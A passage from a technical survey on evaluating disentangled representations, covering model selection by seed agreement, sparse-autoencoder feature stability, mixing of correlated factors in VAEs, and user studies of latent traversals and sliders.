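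Finally, UDR assumes that factors vary continuously along a line. Two models might encode a full rotation as a sine and a cosine measured from different starting angles. Both would describe the rotation equally well, but the matrix entries would be spread out as if one code were a mixture of the other.

### From VAEs to language-model activations

UDR has not become the standard way to choose a model. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) calls unsupervised model selection a significant open problem and uses labels to tune its models instead, for example by selecting its β-VAEs and FactorVAEs by MIG. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) match latents between random seeds to average measurements over several runs rather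 than to choose a model.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) also applied a version of UDR to language models in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. They trained an autoencoder on the differences between a language model's activations for pairs of texts. The autoencoder must describe each difference with few latents, so one latent might represent a change from English to French. They used UDR to choose the learning rate and the strength of the limit on active latents, because the setting with the lowest reconstruction error does not necessarily have the clearest latents.

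Their UDR is simpler than the original. They trained models with five random seeds per setting, computed the mean correlation coefficient for each of the ten pairs of models, and took the median. The coefficient averages the correlations of matched latents and doesn't deduct for similarity to other latents. The two matrices that score 0.81 and 0.35 under the original formula would score 0.9 and 0.7, so the new version distinguishes a good match from an even mixture much less clearly. For two datasets they also plotted the mean of the ten coefficients, which typically rose and fell with the median. Both measure agreement between seeds, not whether the latents match labelled concepts.

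The same comparison can be made between sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activations with thousands of latents, called features, most of which are zero for any one input. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), paired each feature with a unique counterpart from an autoencoder trained with another random seed. For the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features had a close match.

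Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features which fail to recur have little effect individually but together span subspaces that do recur, so these features are not necessarily noise. In an artificial example with known features, the sparse autoencoders recovered the right subspace but divided it into different features for each random seed. The rotated grids of the moving-circle models had the same property.

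All these methods compare latents by their values or directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compares their effects on the network's output, which is closer to matching traversals. In two networks that process images, Li removes one feature, lets the later layers run and records the change in the output, then does the same with the feature's match from another random seed. The pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the number of features. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches.

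Two features can point in the same direction and still fail because they respond to different parts of an image. Li measures the resulting mismatch at the layer where the features are removed as

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ that of the features' activity across the image, and r the ratio of their strengths. For equally strong features, the mismatch stays within a quarter only if c times ρ is at least 0.875. A pair with a directional similarity of 0.95 therefore exceeds the limit if its similarity in activity is 0.9. This rule wrongly predicted the outcome of the full test for at most 1.3 per cent of the pairs in any setting.

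## Correlated factors: mixing hidden by an average score

In dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, every value of one factor occurs equally often with every value of the others. Most real data are less balanced. Tall people tend to have long feet, for example, so a model trained on photographs of people may encode height and foot length together as "size". In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 models, most of them on versions of the three datasets in which two factors were correlated. Of the 180 models trained on one version of 3D Shapes, even the one with the best DCI disentanglement had two latents that each changed both the object's size and the viewing angle.

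### Tying two factors together

Träuble and colleagues rescaled the two chosen factors, a and b, to run from 0 to 1, and drew training images with a probability proportional to

exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²).

The number σ sets how far apart a and b usually are, so a small σ means a strong correlation. With σ = 0.2, an image with both factors at their maximum is about 270,000 times as likely as one with a at its maximum and b at its minimum. This ratio falls to 23 with σ = 0.4 and to less than three with σ = 0.7. The corresponding correlation coefficients are roughly 0.8, a little over 0.4 and under 0.2. All the other factors stayed independent.

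In 3D Shapes they tied object size to viewing angle, and in two further versions they tied the object's colour to either its size or the viewing angle. In dSprites they tied orientation to horizontal position, and in MPI3D they tied together the two directions in which the robot arm moves. For each version and each σ, they trained six types of VAE, each with six settings and five random seeds, or 180 models. Across all versions and values of σ, these unsupervised models make up 2,880 of the total. The other 1,380 received extra information during training.

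### The best of 180 models

The model was trained on the version of 3D Shapes with σ = 0.2. One of its two mixed latents followed the correlation, so the object grew as the viewing angle increased. The other made a smaller change, with size and angle moving in opposite directions. In the table of importances used to compute the DCI score, both latents also helped to predict both size and angle. The uncorrelated factors were well separated.

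Träuble and colleagues typically saw such a pair of latents in models trained with σ = 0.2 or 0.4. With σ = 0.7, the traversals of the model with the best DCI score did not mix size and angle.

DCI disentanglement is an average over latents, so a model can have this fault and still score high. For example, a model trained on 3D Shapes, which has six factors, might have four latents that each encode a different factor perfectly and two that each encode both size and angle equally. Those two latents score 0.61 each, but the model scores 0.87. A model with small faults in every latent could easily score lower, although a person might prefer it.

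### A score for each pair of factors

Träuble and colleagues measured the mixing in all their models by computing a separate score for every pair of factors. They adapted the procedure from *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

1. Train a classifier to predict each factor from the latents, and record how important each latent is for each factor.
2. Choose a threshold, and connect a latent to a factor if its importance is above the threshold.
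3. Lower the threshold step by step. At first each factor connects only to its main latent, but eventually two factors become linked through a latent they share.
4. The pair's score is the threshold at which this happens.

Suppose one latent has an importance of 0.6 for viewing angle and 0.45 for size, and another has 0.4 for angle and 0.55 for size. At a threshold of 0.5, each factor has its own latent. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 links the two factors through the first latent, so the pair scores 0.45. If the 0.45 and 0.4 were both 0.05 instead, the pair would score 0.05. Two factors can also be linked through a third, so they can have a high score without sharing a latent.

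The table gives the results for 3D Shapes, averaged over 180 models for each σ.

| σ | Object size and viewing angle | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| No correlation | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The score for the correlated pair rises steadily with the correlation, while the scores for the other pairs hardly change. This pattern is much better evidence than the traversals of one model, and it agrees with them.

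The effect was weaker on the other two datasets. With σ = 0.2, the correlated pair in dSprites scored 0.17, compared with a median of 0.13 for the other pairs and 0.11 for the same pair without correlation. In MPI3D, the correlated pair scored 0.20 and the median was 0.16.

The size of the effect also depends on how the researcher fills in the table of importances. When Träuble and colleagues used mutual information instead of a classifier, the contrast was larger on dSprites (0.34 against 0.16) than on 3D Shapes (0.28 against 0.20). It was largest on MPI3D (0.54 against 0.25), but the two directions of the robot arm already scored 0.49 without any correlation, so most of that mixing must have another cause.

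### Scores computed on the two factors alone

Träuble and colleagues computed the usual supervised scores for the same models and found no clear trend with the strength of the correlation, whether they used correlated or uncorrelated images. They attributed this partly to averaging over many factors. To test this, they computed each score on the two correlated factors alone. DCI disentanglement then fell as the correlation grew stronger, but the other scores showed a weak trend or none, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation.

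A simple calculation suggests that correlated factors can also lead SAP to rank a mixed model above a perfect one. In this example, two factors have a correlation of 0.8, and the mixed model has one latent for their sum and one for their difference. On correlated images, the sum explains 90 per cent of the variation in each factor and the difference explains 10 per cent. SAP is the gap between the two, 0.8. A perfect model, with one latent per factor, would get only 0.36, because each factor's latent also predicts 64 per cent of the variation in the other. MIG can make a similar error, since it is high when each factor has one clearly best latent, even if that latent is the same for both. DCI disentanglement is 0 for the mixed model and 1 for the perfect one. The β-VAE metric can also fail to detect mixing, as it did for the positions rotated by 30 degrees.

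Averaging should hide one mixed pair of factors more easily than several. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) trained models on data with up to three correlated pairs and σ = 0.1, then scored them on uncorrelated images. For β-VAEs on 3D Shapes, the median DCI disentanglement was 0.71 without correlation, 0.72 with one correlated pair, 0.56 with two and 0.37 with three.

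But correlating a single pair of factors sometimes lowers the average score noticeably. For β-TCVAEs, the median fell from 0.77 to between 0.62 and 0.71, depending on which pair Roth and colleagues correlated. On dSprites, correlating one pair reduced the β-VAE's score from 0.32 to 0.10. With five factors, mixing two evenly lowers a perfect score by only about 0.17, so the correlation had probably damaged other latents in that β-VAE as well.

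Roth and colleagues also proposed a remedy, a training penalty that requires every combination of two latents' values to be possible, however rare, but does not require the latents to be independent. Adding it to a β-VAE raised the median score on 3D Shapes with one correlated pair from 0.72 to 0.81. They published traversals with and without the penalty, each with its DCI score, and saw that the penalty separated factors the plain β-VAE had mixed. The figure shows the best of ten random seeds and, for each model, only the latent most closely associated with one of the factors, so it cannot show whether a second latent still changes that factor. The printed score cannot show this either, because it is an average for the whole model.

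Researchers still judge models of correlated data by such averages. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) tests its method on 3D Shapes with one, two and three correlated pairs of factors. DCI disentanglement was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 in each correlated case, and the paper concludes that the method is robust. The paper describes the correlation as 0.1, which would be weak, but its table gives σ = 0.1, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.9.

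The result with three pairs supports the paper's conclusion, because mixing the factors evenly in all three pairs would limit the score to 0.61. The result with one pair is weaker evidence, because the drop of 0.04 is smaller than the spread between random seeds, and a score of 0.80 is possible even if one pair is badly mixed.

### Why a perfect fit requires mixing

The mixing results at least partly from a VAE's target distribution, which treats the latents as independent. If one latent encoded only size and another only viewing angle, random draws from that distribution would combine sizes and angles freely. The decoder would then produce many images that almost never occur in the data, so the model could not match the data's distribution.

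Träuble and colleagues proved this, assuming that the model can render any given factors correctly, so that only the mapping between latents and factors matters. The mismatch between generated and real images then equals the mismatch between generated and real factor values. A disentangled model generates independent factors, but the real factors are correlated, so some mismatch always remains. An entangled model can remove it if a smooth, reversible mapping turns the correlated factors into independent latents.

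For two normally distributed factors with equal variance, their sum and difference are such latents, since they are independent even when the factors are correlated. This matches the two directions in the traversals. The calculation also shows how much a model gains by mixing. With a correlation of r, the mismatch of a disentangled model is at least

−½ ln(1 − r²)

nats per image. That is 0.51 nats for a correlation of 0.8, but only about 0.01 for 0.16, the approximate value for σ = 0.7. Models gain almost nothing by mixing weakly correlated factors, which would explain why they mostly kept them apart.

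The results for FactorVAE, which directly penalizes dependence between latents, fit this account. A stronger push for independence helps when the factors are independent but can do harm when they are correlated. Without correlation, FactorVAE separated size and angle better than the β-VAE, with a pairwise score of 0.03 compared with 0.08. With σ = 0.2, it separated them less well than the β-VAE, with a score of 0.48 compared with 0.38.

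The proof does not guarantee that a trained VAE will mix correlated factors. Training maximises only a lower bound on the likelihood, and the encoder's noise also pushes the latents towards having orthogonal effects on the image. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* attributes disentanglement in VAEs to both independence and orthogonality, and suggests that this is why VAEs succeed on synthetic data with well-separated factors and fail when factors depend on one another.

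### Mixed latents can produce more natural traversals

A viewer who does not know the factors could easily miss this kind of mixing. In the traversal that follows the correlation, large objects appear at large viewing angles, as they do in the training data, so the row looks like a single coherent change.

The other mixed latent looks harmless because even a full traversal changes size and angle only a little. With a correlation of 0.8, the data vary only a third as much across the correlation line as along it. Träuble and colleagues noticed that such a traversal often seemed to stay within the normal scatter of the training images. A viewer may take the change for a minor adjustment, or think the latent is barely used.

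A disentangled model would produce stranger pictures. Suppose the starting image has an average size and angle, and a latent changes only the size. If size and angle have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of size at any one angle is 0.6 times the overall standard deviation. Raising the size by three overall standard deviations moves it five standard deviations of the sizes at that angle, so the decoder has to generate an object unlike any it was trained on. When factors are strongly correlated, a row of familiar pictures across the full range of a traversal may therefore be a sign of mixing.

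Some decoders work better than others outside the training data. Träuble and colleagues' best-scoring model correctly reconstructed images of large objects at small viewing angles, a combination with practically zero probability in training. When they started traversals from such images, the latents for the other factors worked as usual, and the two mixed latents still changed both size and angle. In a plot of those two latents, the codes of the new images extended the grid formed by the training images. For this model, traversals outside the training data were as informative as those inside it.

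Results were worse on photographs of faces. *dpVAEs* (2019) shows traversals of an InfoVAE in which some faces have far too many teeth and others dissolve into noise. The paper attributes such failures to "pockets", low-probability regions that a straight path through latent space can cross. It proposes a learned mapping that bends the path around them. Without such a mapping, a viewer may not be able to tell whether a distorted face reflects a fault in the latent or only a lack of training images in that region.

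### Repair with 100 labels

The mixed latents still contain both factors, so a researcher with a few labels can separate the factors after training. Träuble and colleagues used the labels to find the two latents that mattered most for size and viewing angle. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the two factors from those latents, and replaced the latents with the predictions.

With 100 labelled images, about 0.02 per cent of the dataset, the average pairwise score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 for σ = 0.2 and from 0.26 to 0.10 for σ = 0.4. More labels barely helped. With 10,000, the score for σ = 0.2 fell only to 0.15, well above the 0.08 for models trained without correlation.

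The regression needs two latents that contain the correlated factors and little else. It also needs factors with a natural order, which colour does not have. A small neural network with 1,000 labels reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and viewing angle.

The alternative is to prevent the mixing during training. Träuble and colleagues trained β-VAEs on pairs of images that differed in only one factor, without telling the model which one. The training method estimates which latents are unchanged within a pair and gives them the same value for both images. Changing only size would alter both the sum and the difference of size and angle, so the method favours a separate latent for size. The models often reached a perfect DCI score at every strength of correlation, even though the training pairs had the same correlation. A plot of the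 latents in the best model for σ = 0.2 also showed size and angle lying along separate axes.

### Scores for dependent factors

The same model can score differently depending on how correlated the factors are in the images used for scoring. Joshi and colleagues showed this in *Who Guards the Guardians?* by keeping artificial encoders fixed and varying only the correlation between the factors. For an entangled encoder, the mean correlation coefficient approached 1 as the correlation grew. For example, a code that rotates two factors by 30 degrees scores 0.87 when they are independent and 0.96 when their correlation is 0.95. A traversal from a given starting image would be the same in both cases. DCI disentanglement did not have this problem, but it fell so close to zero for entangled encoders that their scores were hard to tell apart from those of encoders that had learned nothing useful.

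*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* proposes two scores for data with dependent factors. Minimality is the share of a latent's information that concerns its main factor, and sufficiency is the share of a factor's information that its best latent contains. In tests on hand-built codes, a perfect code scored 1 on both, however strongly the factors depended on one another. When the dependence was strong, the same code scored below the maximum on MIG, SAP and the FactorVAE metric.

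However, both scores also rise by design for a mixed code as the factors become more dependent. If size almost determines viewing angle, a latent that contains both holds little information beyond size. The higher score is reasonable if the goal is to predict factors in similar data. But Träuble and colleagues wanted models that could vary the two factors separately, and for that purpose the new scores would understate the mixing they had found.

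In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared scores with the effect of changing one latent in a language model, a test closer to a traversal. They generated sentences with labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often positive sentiment coincided with science. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small language models. Most features predicted only one concept, so DCI disentanglement was high.

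Mueller and colleagues then set the best feature for each concept to five times its normal maximum and used classifiers on the model's final layer to measure what changed. The target concept usually became stronger, but many other concepts also became stronger or weaker. They divided the effect on the target by the sum of the effects on the values of all other concepts. This ratio averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the type of autoencoder. With about eight other values, a ratio of 0.5 means that a typical side effect is a quarter as large as the intended one.

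The pattern was similar whether the correlation in the training sentences was 0.1 or 0.9, so correlated data cannot be the main cause. The scores measure what a feature responds to, while the intervention measures how it affects later layers. Intervening at five times the normal maximum may also have added to the side effects.

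## Tests with people: do traversals let readers understand a model?

In most of the comparisons so far, the people who judged the traversals had also trained the models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues tested 195 online participants. Participants who moved sliders to rebuild an image did far better with a disentangled model than with an entangled one, in line with the supervised scores. Participants who guessed the value of a latent from traversals or example images showed no clear difference between the two models.

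### Guessing a latent and rebuilding an image

Ross and colleagues used dSprites and a dataset of their own called Sinelines. Each item in Sinelines is a curve of 64 points, the sum of a straight line and a sine wave:

x(t) = slope × t + intercept + amplitude × sin(frequency × t + phase).

Both datasets have five factors, and every model had five latents. The researchers compared a plain autoencoder, an ordinary VAE and a "ground-truth" generator, whose latents are the true factors. A plain autoencoder lacks the noise and KL penalty that push a VAE towards particular axes. The ground-truth generator was a decoder trained to draw an image from its factors for dSprites, and the formula itself for Sinelines.

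In the guessing task, participants saw an image or a curve and decided whether one of its latents was low (1st to 5th percentile), medium (48th to 52nd) or high (95th to 99th). They answered two questions about each latent and learned the right answer after each question. Some participants had traversals, shown as five rows of seven steps, each row from a different starting code. Others had 24 example images, sorted into low, medium and high. Both groups could ask for more.

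The slider task, which Ross and colleagues call interactive reconstruction, works as follows.

1. The program picks two random codes and decodes them into a starting image and a target.
2. The participant moves five sliders, one for each latent. The image changes immediately, and a percentage shows how well it matches the target.
3. The puzzle ends when the match reaches 90 per cent. After 30 seconds of trying, the participant may skip it.

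For dSprites, the black background doesn't count towards the match, so two shapes of equal area have to overlap by 90 per cent.

Ninety people took part in this half of the study, 15 for each combination of dataset and task (sliders, traversals or examples). Each person did one task with all three models. In a pilot study, three other people thought aloud as they worked. Because Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests across the whole study, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.00011, not the usual 0.05.

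### The two tasks gave different results

| Dataset and model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Slider puzzles solved | Correct guesses from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 61% |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 76% |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 75% |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 81% |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 67% |
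| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 65% |

The slider task ranked the models in the same order as DCI disentanglement and MIG. On both datasets, the gap between the autoencoder and the ground truth was significant even at the strict threshold, but the VAE's differences from those two models were not.

In the guessing task, random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. With examples, participants did best on Sinelines with the entangled autoencoder. With traversals on dSprites, they were right 56 per cent of the time for the autoencoder, 73 per cent for the VAE and 60 per cent for the ground truth. None of the differences in this task was significant. This lack of significance is by itself weak evidence that the models were equally easy, because with 15 people the average difference between two models has to be about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individual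 differences to be significant. But the small number of participants would not explain why the autoencoder came first on Sinelines.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, whether the latent they had just guessed made sense. With traversals of dSprites, they rated the badly entangled autoencoder almost the same as the perfectly disentangled ground truth, with averages of 3.37 and 3.41.

The models rank in the same order on the slider results as on the scores, but the gaps between them differ. In puzzles solved, the VAE was about 60 per cent of the way from the autoencoder to the ground truth on both datasets. In DCI disentanglement it was less than a third of the way, and in MIG at most an eighth. The VAEs for the two datasets also had the same DCI disentanglement, 0.40, but people found the dSprites VAE more difficult. On a seven-point scale of difficulty, they rated it 6.2, close to the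 autoencoder's 6.9, and rated the Sinelines VAE 4.1, close to the ground truth's 4.0.

The think-aloud sessions suggest a reason. The Sinelines VAE had one latent for the slope of the curve and another for its height, and a participant quickly found both. In the dSprites VAE, two latents moved the shape diagonally. A participant noticed this but found it confusing and had to experiment with the two sliders. Watters and colleagues regarded such a rotation of the position axes as harmless, but it made the model harder for this participant to use.

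Ross and colleagues chose the autoencoder and the ground truth because they expected them to be at opposite extremes. The slider task clearly separates these two, but researchers more often need to choose between several VAEs of similar quality, which is a much harder test.

### Why guessing did not require understanding

Participants could answer the guessing questions by finding the picture that looked most like the one they were shown. One described matching pictures directly, without trying to separate the latents, and another called the method "blind trust" in visual matching. With the Sinelines autoencoder, matching was sometimes trivial because its examples of low and high values varied so little.

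Some questions about the ground-truth generator were nearly impossible to answer, however well a person understood it. In dSprites, for example, a low rotation value turns the shape by at most about 18 degrees in one direction, and a high value turns it by about the same amount in the other, so the two look almost alike. A medium value is close to a half turn, which turns hearts upside down but leaves squares and ovals looking unchanged. Someone who knows exactly what the latent does but overlooks small tilts would be right a third of the time for squares and ovals and two thirds of the time for hearts, or 44 per cent overall. Ross and colleagues found that accuracy fell to near 33 per cent for some factors, especially periodic ones such as rotation and phase.

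Sinelines has a similar problem with amplitude. When the frequency is low and the phase is near zero, the sine term is close to amplitude × frequency × t, which is a straight line. A larger amplitude then looks just like a steeper slope. When the amplitude is low, a change in frequency hardly alters the curve.

The slider task avoids these problems because participants only have to produce the right picture. If both ends of the rotation slider give the same picture, participants can choose either one.

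The guessing task is therefore a poor test of what traversals can show. A researcher reading a published figure wants to know whether each row changes only one thing, but the participants were not asked to judge that. Ross and colleagues included the task as a baseline, modelled on existing tests of interpretability, and deliberately gave it features they considered bad for learning. It shows each latent separately, puts the pictures and the question in different parts of the screen, and gives feedback only after an answer.

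### Rows that hide sideways movement

Laying out the traversals in rows also affected the answers. Participants struggled with horizontal position, which moves the shape along the row, but were almost always right about vertical position in the ground-truth model. With example images, accuracy on both factors fell between these two levels. The row therefore seems to have made vertical movement easier to see and horizontal movement harder. A column of images would presumably have the opposite effect.

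One participant in the pilot study found changes easier to detect on the right side of a row and attributed this to the habit of reading left to right. The same person preferred the sorted examples to the traversals, which required them to imagine where "low" ended and "medium" began.

Ross and colleagues suggest showing spatial changes over time rather than across the page. A slider does this, and so does an animation.

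### Handwritten digits and excluded participants

The other 105 participants used only sliders, with models trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Each person worked with one model, with 15 people per model. MNIST has no complete list of factors, so Ross and colleagues had no DCI disentanglement or MIG scores to compare with the results.

With five latents, participants solved 38 per cent of the puzzles for the autoencoder, 40 per cent for the VAE, 51 per cent for InfoGAN and 62 per cent for β-TCVAE. The highest rate, 73 per cent, was for a β-TCVAE trained with digit labels and given an extra control for choosing the digit. With ten latents, participants solved 35 per cent for the autoencoder and 71 per cent for the model with digit labels.

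Ross and colleagues concluded that methods that improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make models of real data easier to understand. The evidence is strongest for the model with digit labels, but there, one click on the right digit brings the image close to the target even if the person understands none of the sliders. The evidence is weaker for methods without labels. The VAE was hardly better than the autoencoder, and the published averages and spreads imply a p-value of about 0.01 for the β-TCVAE's lead, far above the study's significance threshold.

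In the guessing task, the researchers used results only from people who passed practice questions about circles that varied in just radius and colour. This excluded 29 per cent of those shown traversals and 9 per cent of those shown examples. Some of the excluded people may not have been paying attention, but the difference suggests that traversals were harder to learn to read.

On MNIST, the researchers excluded participants who solved none of the seven puzzles, which made the worst models look better. This left 42 per cent of participants for the ten-latent autoencoder and 88 per cent for the ten-latent model with digit labels. Including everyone would have lowered the success rate from 35 to about 15 per cent for the autoencoder, and from 71 to about 62 per cent for the model with labels.

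The slider task also fails to penalise missing factors, as do DCI disentanglement and UDR. Each target comes from the model under test, so a model that cannot rotate a shape will never produce a target that requires rotation. The three-latent β-VAE that ignored orientation would give people fewer working sliders and easier puzzles. Ross and colleagues discuss the related objection that people may stumble on a solution more easily when a model's outputs vary less. They reply that the model with digit labels reproduced digits more accurately than the β-TCVAE, so people had more possible images to search, yet they still did better with it. But the digit control could also explain why they did better.

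### Do people give a latent the same name?

Ten students thought aloud as they worked with three of the MNIST models, and could type a name next to each slider. Five of them used the five-latent versions. For the autoencoder, four latents received one name each and the fifth received none. For the model with digit labels, all five students named the same latent as some kind of rotation or skew, such as "ccw" (counterclockwise), "LR Skew" and "rotate". The results for the β-TCVAE fell between these two. One student named one of its latents "thickness", another named it "closedness", and two others named it after the digits it changed between.

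Names like "3-5-6" describe a latent that changes the digit itself, so they show that people can detect mixing. The students also recognised inactive latents. At least four of the five who used the ten-latent β-TCVAE wrote "nothing", "ignore" or something similar beside the same three sliders.

The students' ratings also differed between models, unlike those from the guessing task. Asked whether they understood many of the latents, they gave the five-latent autoencoder 1.4 out of 5 and the model with digit labels 3.6. The rating for the model with digit labels fell to 2.4 when it had ten latents. Because the students moved the sliders themselves, these results do not show that they would have reached the same names from a printed row. The researchers also decided by eye which names counted as consistent.

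In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) measured agreement on a larger scale. They showed online workers pairs of images from a GAN, before and after a step in some direction of its latent space, and asked them to describe the main changes. They collected ten descriptions for each of 1,800 directions: 600 random, 600 from GANSpace and 600 from their own method, which looks for changes that leave one layer of the network almost unaffected.

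People's descriptions of the GANSpace directions agreed no more than their descriptions of the random ones. BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases, was 8.2 for GANSpace and 8.9 for random directions, and BERTScore, a measure of similar meaning, was 0.34 and 0.38, respectively. The new method had the lowest BLEU (7.2) but the highest BERTScore (0.39), so its ranking depends on the measure. The random directions may have scored higher than GANSpace partly because people described them with fewer different words, which makes overlaps more likely. Agreement also does not prove disentanglement, because ten people could all write that snow appears and the sky turns dark, which are two changes.

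Two researchers reading more material can agree well, at least on the latents they manage to name. In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, the two authors separately labelled animated traversals of each latent from 15 starting faces. They agreed on 14 of the 16 latents that received a label, but the other eight received no label or inconsistent ones. They therefore agreed on a name for 58 per cent of all 24 latents.

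Other specialists have had less success. *Heterogeneous patterning behavior emerges from human stem cell-based embryo model* examined seven images for each latent of a model of gastruloids, clusters of stem cells that imitate an early embryo, and could not readily interpret most of the latents. One moved the cluster sideways, and another changed the size of a central region. In *Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes links ophthalmic imaging to cardiovascular and neurological traits*, many traversals of eye images changed the brightness diffusely, so the researchers added maps of the difference at each pixel. A latent that a specialist cannot name may be entangled, but it may also represent one real property that has no name yet or is too faint to see.

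Telling latents apart is easier than naming them. In *Explaining in Style* (2021), participants were highly accurate at identifying the six most important coordinates of a GAN from their visible effects. The researchers took this as evidence that the coordinates were distinct and coherent. The Sinelines result suggests some caution, since people in that test could match pictures for an entangled model without understanding it.

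### Traversals as previews on sliders

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) combined the slider task with traversals. In the study, 138 people rebuilt faces from StyleGAN2 using between one and ten sliders, each controlling a GANSpace direction. Everyone did seven puzzles with plain sliders and seven with a strip of five preview images on each slider. A strip is a short traversal that starts from the current face, and all the strips changed whenever the person moved any slider. The study showed no match percentage, because some of Ross and colleagues' participants had watched only that number.

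Dang and colleagues estimated that the preview strips reduced the number of moves by 17 per cent and the number of times people overshot the right position by 28 per cent. Both reductions grew with the number of sliders. People with plain sliders typically began by moving away from the target as they tried out the controls, then went down the list in order. People with previews skipped this trial phase and moved between sliders more selectively.

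However, the strips did not make people significantly faster or more accurate, and hardly raised their ratings of how interpretable the sliders were. The strips took 0.7 to 2.5 seconds to update, which may have hidden a time saving. Dang and colleagues concluded that previews help people predict which slider to move and how far, but are not enough for an in-depth understanding of the latents. When asked how to improve the interface, 35 per cent of respondents wanted text labels.

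The number of sliders had a larger effect. Each additional slider increased the number of moves by about 19 per cent and made people less confident, so Dang and colleagues recommend showing no more than three to five at once, fewer than the ten latents of a typical VAE. The study used only one generative model, so it cannot show whether traversals help people distinguish a disentangled model from an entangled one.

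### Small side effects that mislead readers

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested rows of images on a task with known right answers. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal, which differ in the position of their legs, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. In the training images, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also related to its kind, so the classifier used them too. The background and the animal's posture were irrelevant. Participants had to decide which of these five attributes the classifier relied on.

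One group saw rows of images produced by moving along the direction in latent space that changes the classifier's output. These rows are like traversals, except that the direction can combine many latents. Another group saw only a grid of ordinary images, sorted by the classifier's output. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Rows along one direction | Sorted grid |
|---|---|---|
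| Legs | 100 | 86 |
| Colour | 82 | 59 |
| Shape of blocks | 90 | 93 |
| Posture | 71 | 70 |
| Background | 79 | 96 |
| All five | 84.5 | 80.8 |

The overall difference was not significant, although the rows made the legs and the colour easier to identify. The rows also led more people to think that the background mattered.

The background did change slightly along the rows. Sixt and colleagues measured the change with a separate neural network and found that it was about a tenth as large as the change in the animal's colour. Of the participants who saw the rows, 29 wrote that the background did not change and 21 noticed that it did. Twelve of those 21 concluded that the background was relevant, and the other 9 concluded that the change was too small to matter.

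Watters and colleagues had warned that viewers miss faint side effects. These answers show that many do, and that those who notice a side effect may overrate it. Readers of published traversals must also decide for themselves how large a second change has to be before a latent counts as entangled, because the papers rarely give a threshold.

This is among the better-controlled studies of its kind. Sixt and colleagues registered their main hypotheses in advance, and participants had to watch three tutorial videos and pass comprehension tests. The researchers collected 240 responses and analysed 192, excluding those with copied answers or serious misunderstandings. The comparisons for individual attributes were not planned in advance, but they were corrected for multiple testing.

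### Radiologists and animated X-rays

In medicine, a reader has to decide whether a particular prediction is right. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) encoded a chest X-ray with an autoencoder, moved the code in the direction that lowers a classifier's prediction, and decoded each step into a frame of an animation. For instance, if the classifier had predicted an enlarged heart, the heart should shrink during the animation.

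Two radiologists, one of them apparently a co-author, each rated their confidence in 240 positive predictions, half of which were false, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated each prediction twice, once with the animation and once with conventional heatmaps. Their confidence in correct predictions was significantly higher with the animation, by 0.15 points (p = 0.01). Their confidence in false predictions should have been lower with the animation, but it was 0.04 points higher, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.57). Cohen and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of overconfidence, though they noted that some of the labels might be wrong.

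The gap in ratings between correct and false predictions widened by only 0.11 points, with a standard error of about 0.09 if the ratings are treated as independent, so the animation may not have helped the radiologists tell them apart at all. They still found the animation more intuitive and felt more confident that the classifier was using the right feature.

The animation did expose some specific errors. According to *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a shorter report of the same experiment, the classifier sometimes mistook an implanted port for a mass, which was clear because the port shrank in the animation. Readers' confidence in predictions of a mass rose by 0.25 points when the predictions were correct and fell by 0.15 points when they were false.

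Cohen and colleagues also found that a score conflicted with their own visual judgement. They measured how well the changed pixels overlapped with the region an expert had marked. Autoencoders with larger codes had higher overlap, but their animations looked worse, with abrupt steps and changes that seemed unrelated to the disease. The overlap score depends only on where the pixels change, so it can be high even if the changes make no medical sense.

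### Tools that depend on their users' opinions

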